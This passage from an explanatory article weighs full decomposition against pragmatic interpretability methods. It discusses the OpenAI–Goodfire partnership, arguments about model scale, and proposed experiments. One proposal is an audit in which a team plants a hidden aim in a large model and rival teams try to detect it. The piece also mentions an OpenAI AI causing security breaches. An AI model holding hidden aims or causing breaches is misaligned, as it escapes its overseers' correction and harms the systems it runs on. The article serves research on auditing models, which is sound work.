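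Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

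The partnership shows that a leading company expects interpretability to help with training, but monitoring and debugging do not require a complete decomposition. It could still produce evidence on whether full decomposition can keep up with larger models, because Goodfire may now be able to check whether the neurons in OpenAI's private models are as readable as those in open ones.

### Easier to read in detail, harder as a whole

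The idea that larger networks might be easier to understand is older than Cammarata's essay. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* suggested, much as Olah did, that a network with too few neurons has to compress different things together. Cammarata's smaller image classifiers are evidence against this, because they were readable too.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts describes the sceptics' view that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. Potts replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic and built by people. But people also built the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, and standard methods revealed little about it.

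Both sides could be right, because each neuron could be easier to label in a larger model while the explanation of a single prediction gets longer. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so the explanation could be about 20 times as long.

### How much time there is

Nanda and colleagues want their research to pay off within about ten years, and particularly value results within two to five, because they think AI could quite possibly reach a broadly human level in that time. Even if that took 20 years, they would favour frequent tests, since they doubt that long projects without clear milestones make good progress. They would therefore not return to their old agenda just because they had more time.

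Rapid progress in AI could also help full decomposition keep up. If AI agents become able to do most interpretability research, work that would take people decades might take months. But those agents would probably be harder to understand than today's models, and people would have to check the agents' explanations of systems much like the agents themselves. Faster progress therefore helps only if people can verify an explanation much more easily than they can find one.

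### Results that would change the dispute

An audit of a large model would be a good test of whether full decomposition is worth the effort. One team could plant a hidden aim in the model without leaving a description of it in the training data. Other teams would then look for the aim, some using a decomposition and others only probes, steering and conversation, and all would have equal time and computation. Repeated wins for the teams with a decomposition would give Nanda and colleagues the practical results they ask for. If the simple methods kept winning as models grew, Gao and Goodfire would have less reason to expect that progress towards full understanding will help before it is complete.

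Measuring accuracy at different model sizes would be equally informative. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues identified as necessary performed as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. If that percentage stayed the same or rose for a model 100 times as large, without a disproportionate increase in computation, it would be hard to argue that errors will always prevent full decomposition. If it fell to 1%, that would suggest the method captures less of what makes large models capable.

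Pragmatic researchers would have to reconsider if steering vectors and probes stopped working on new models and nobody could say why. This kind of failure follows from Gao's argument. Ambitious researchers need a way to shorten explanations that involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. The number of neurons would matter much less if they found groups of neurons in a large model that they could replace with summaries as short as Simon's one thermometer per room, and could use those summaries to predict the model's behaviour on new tasks.
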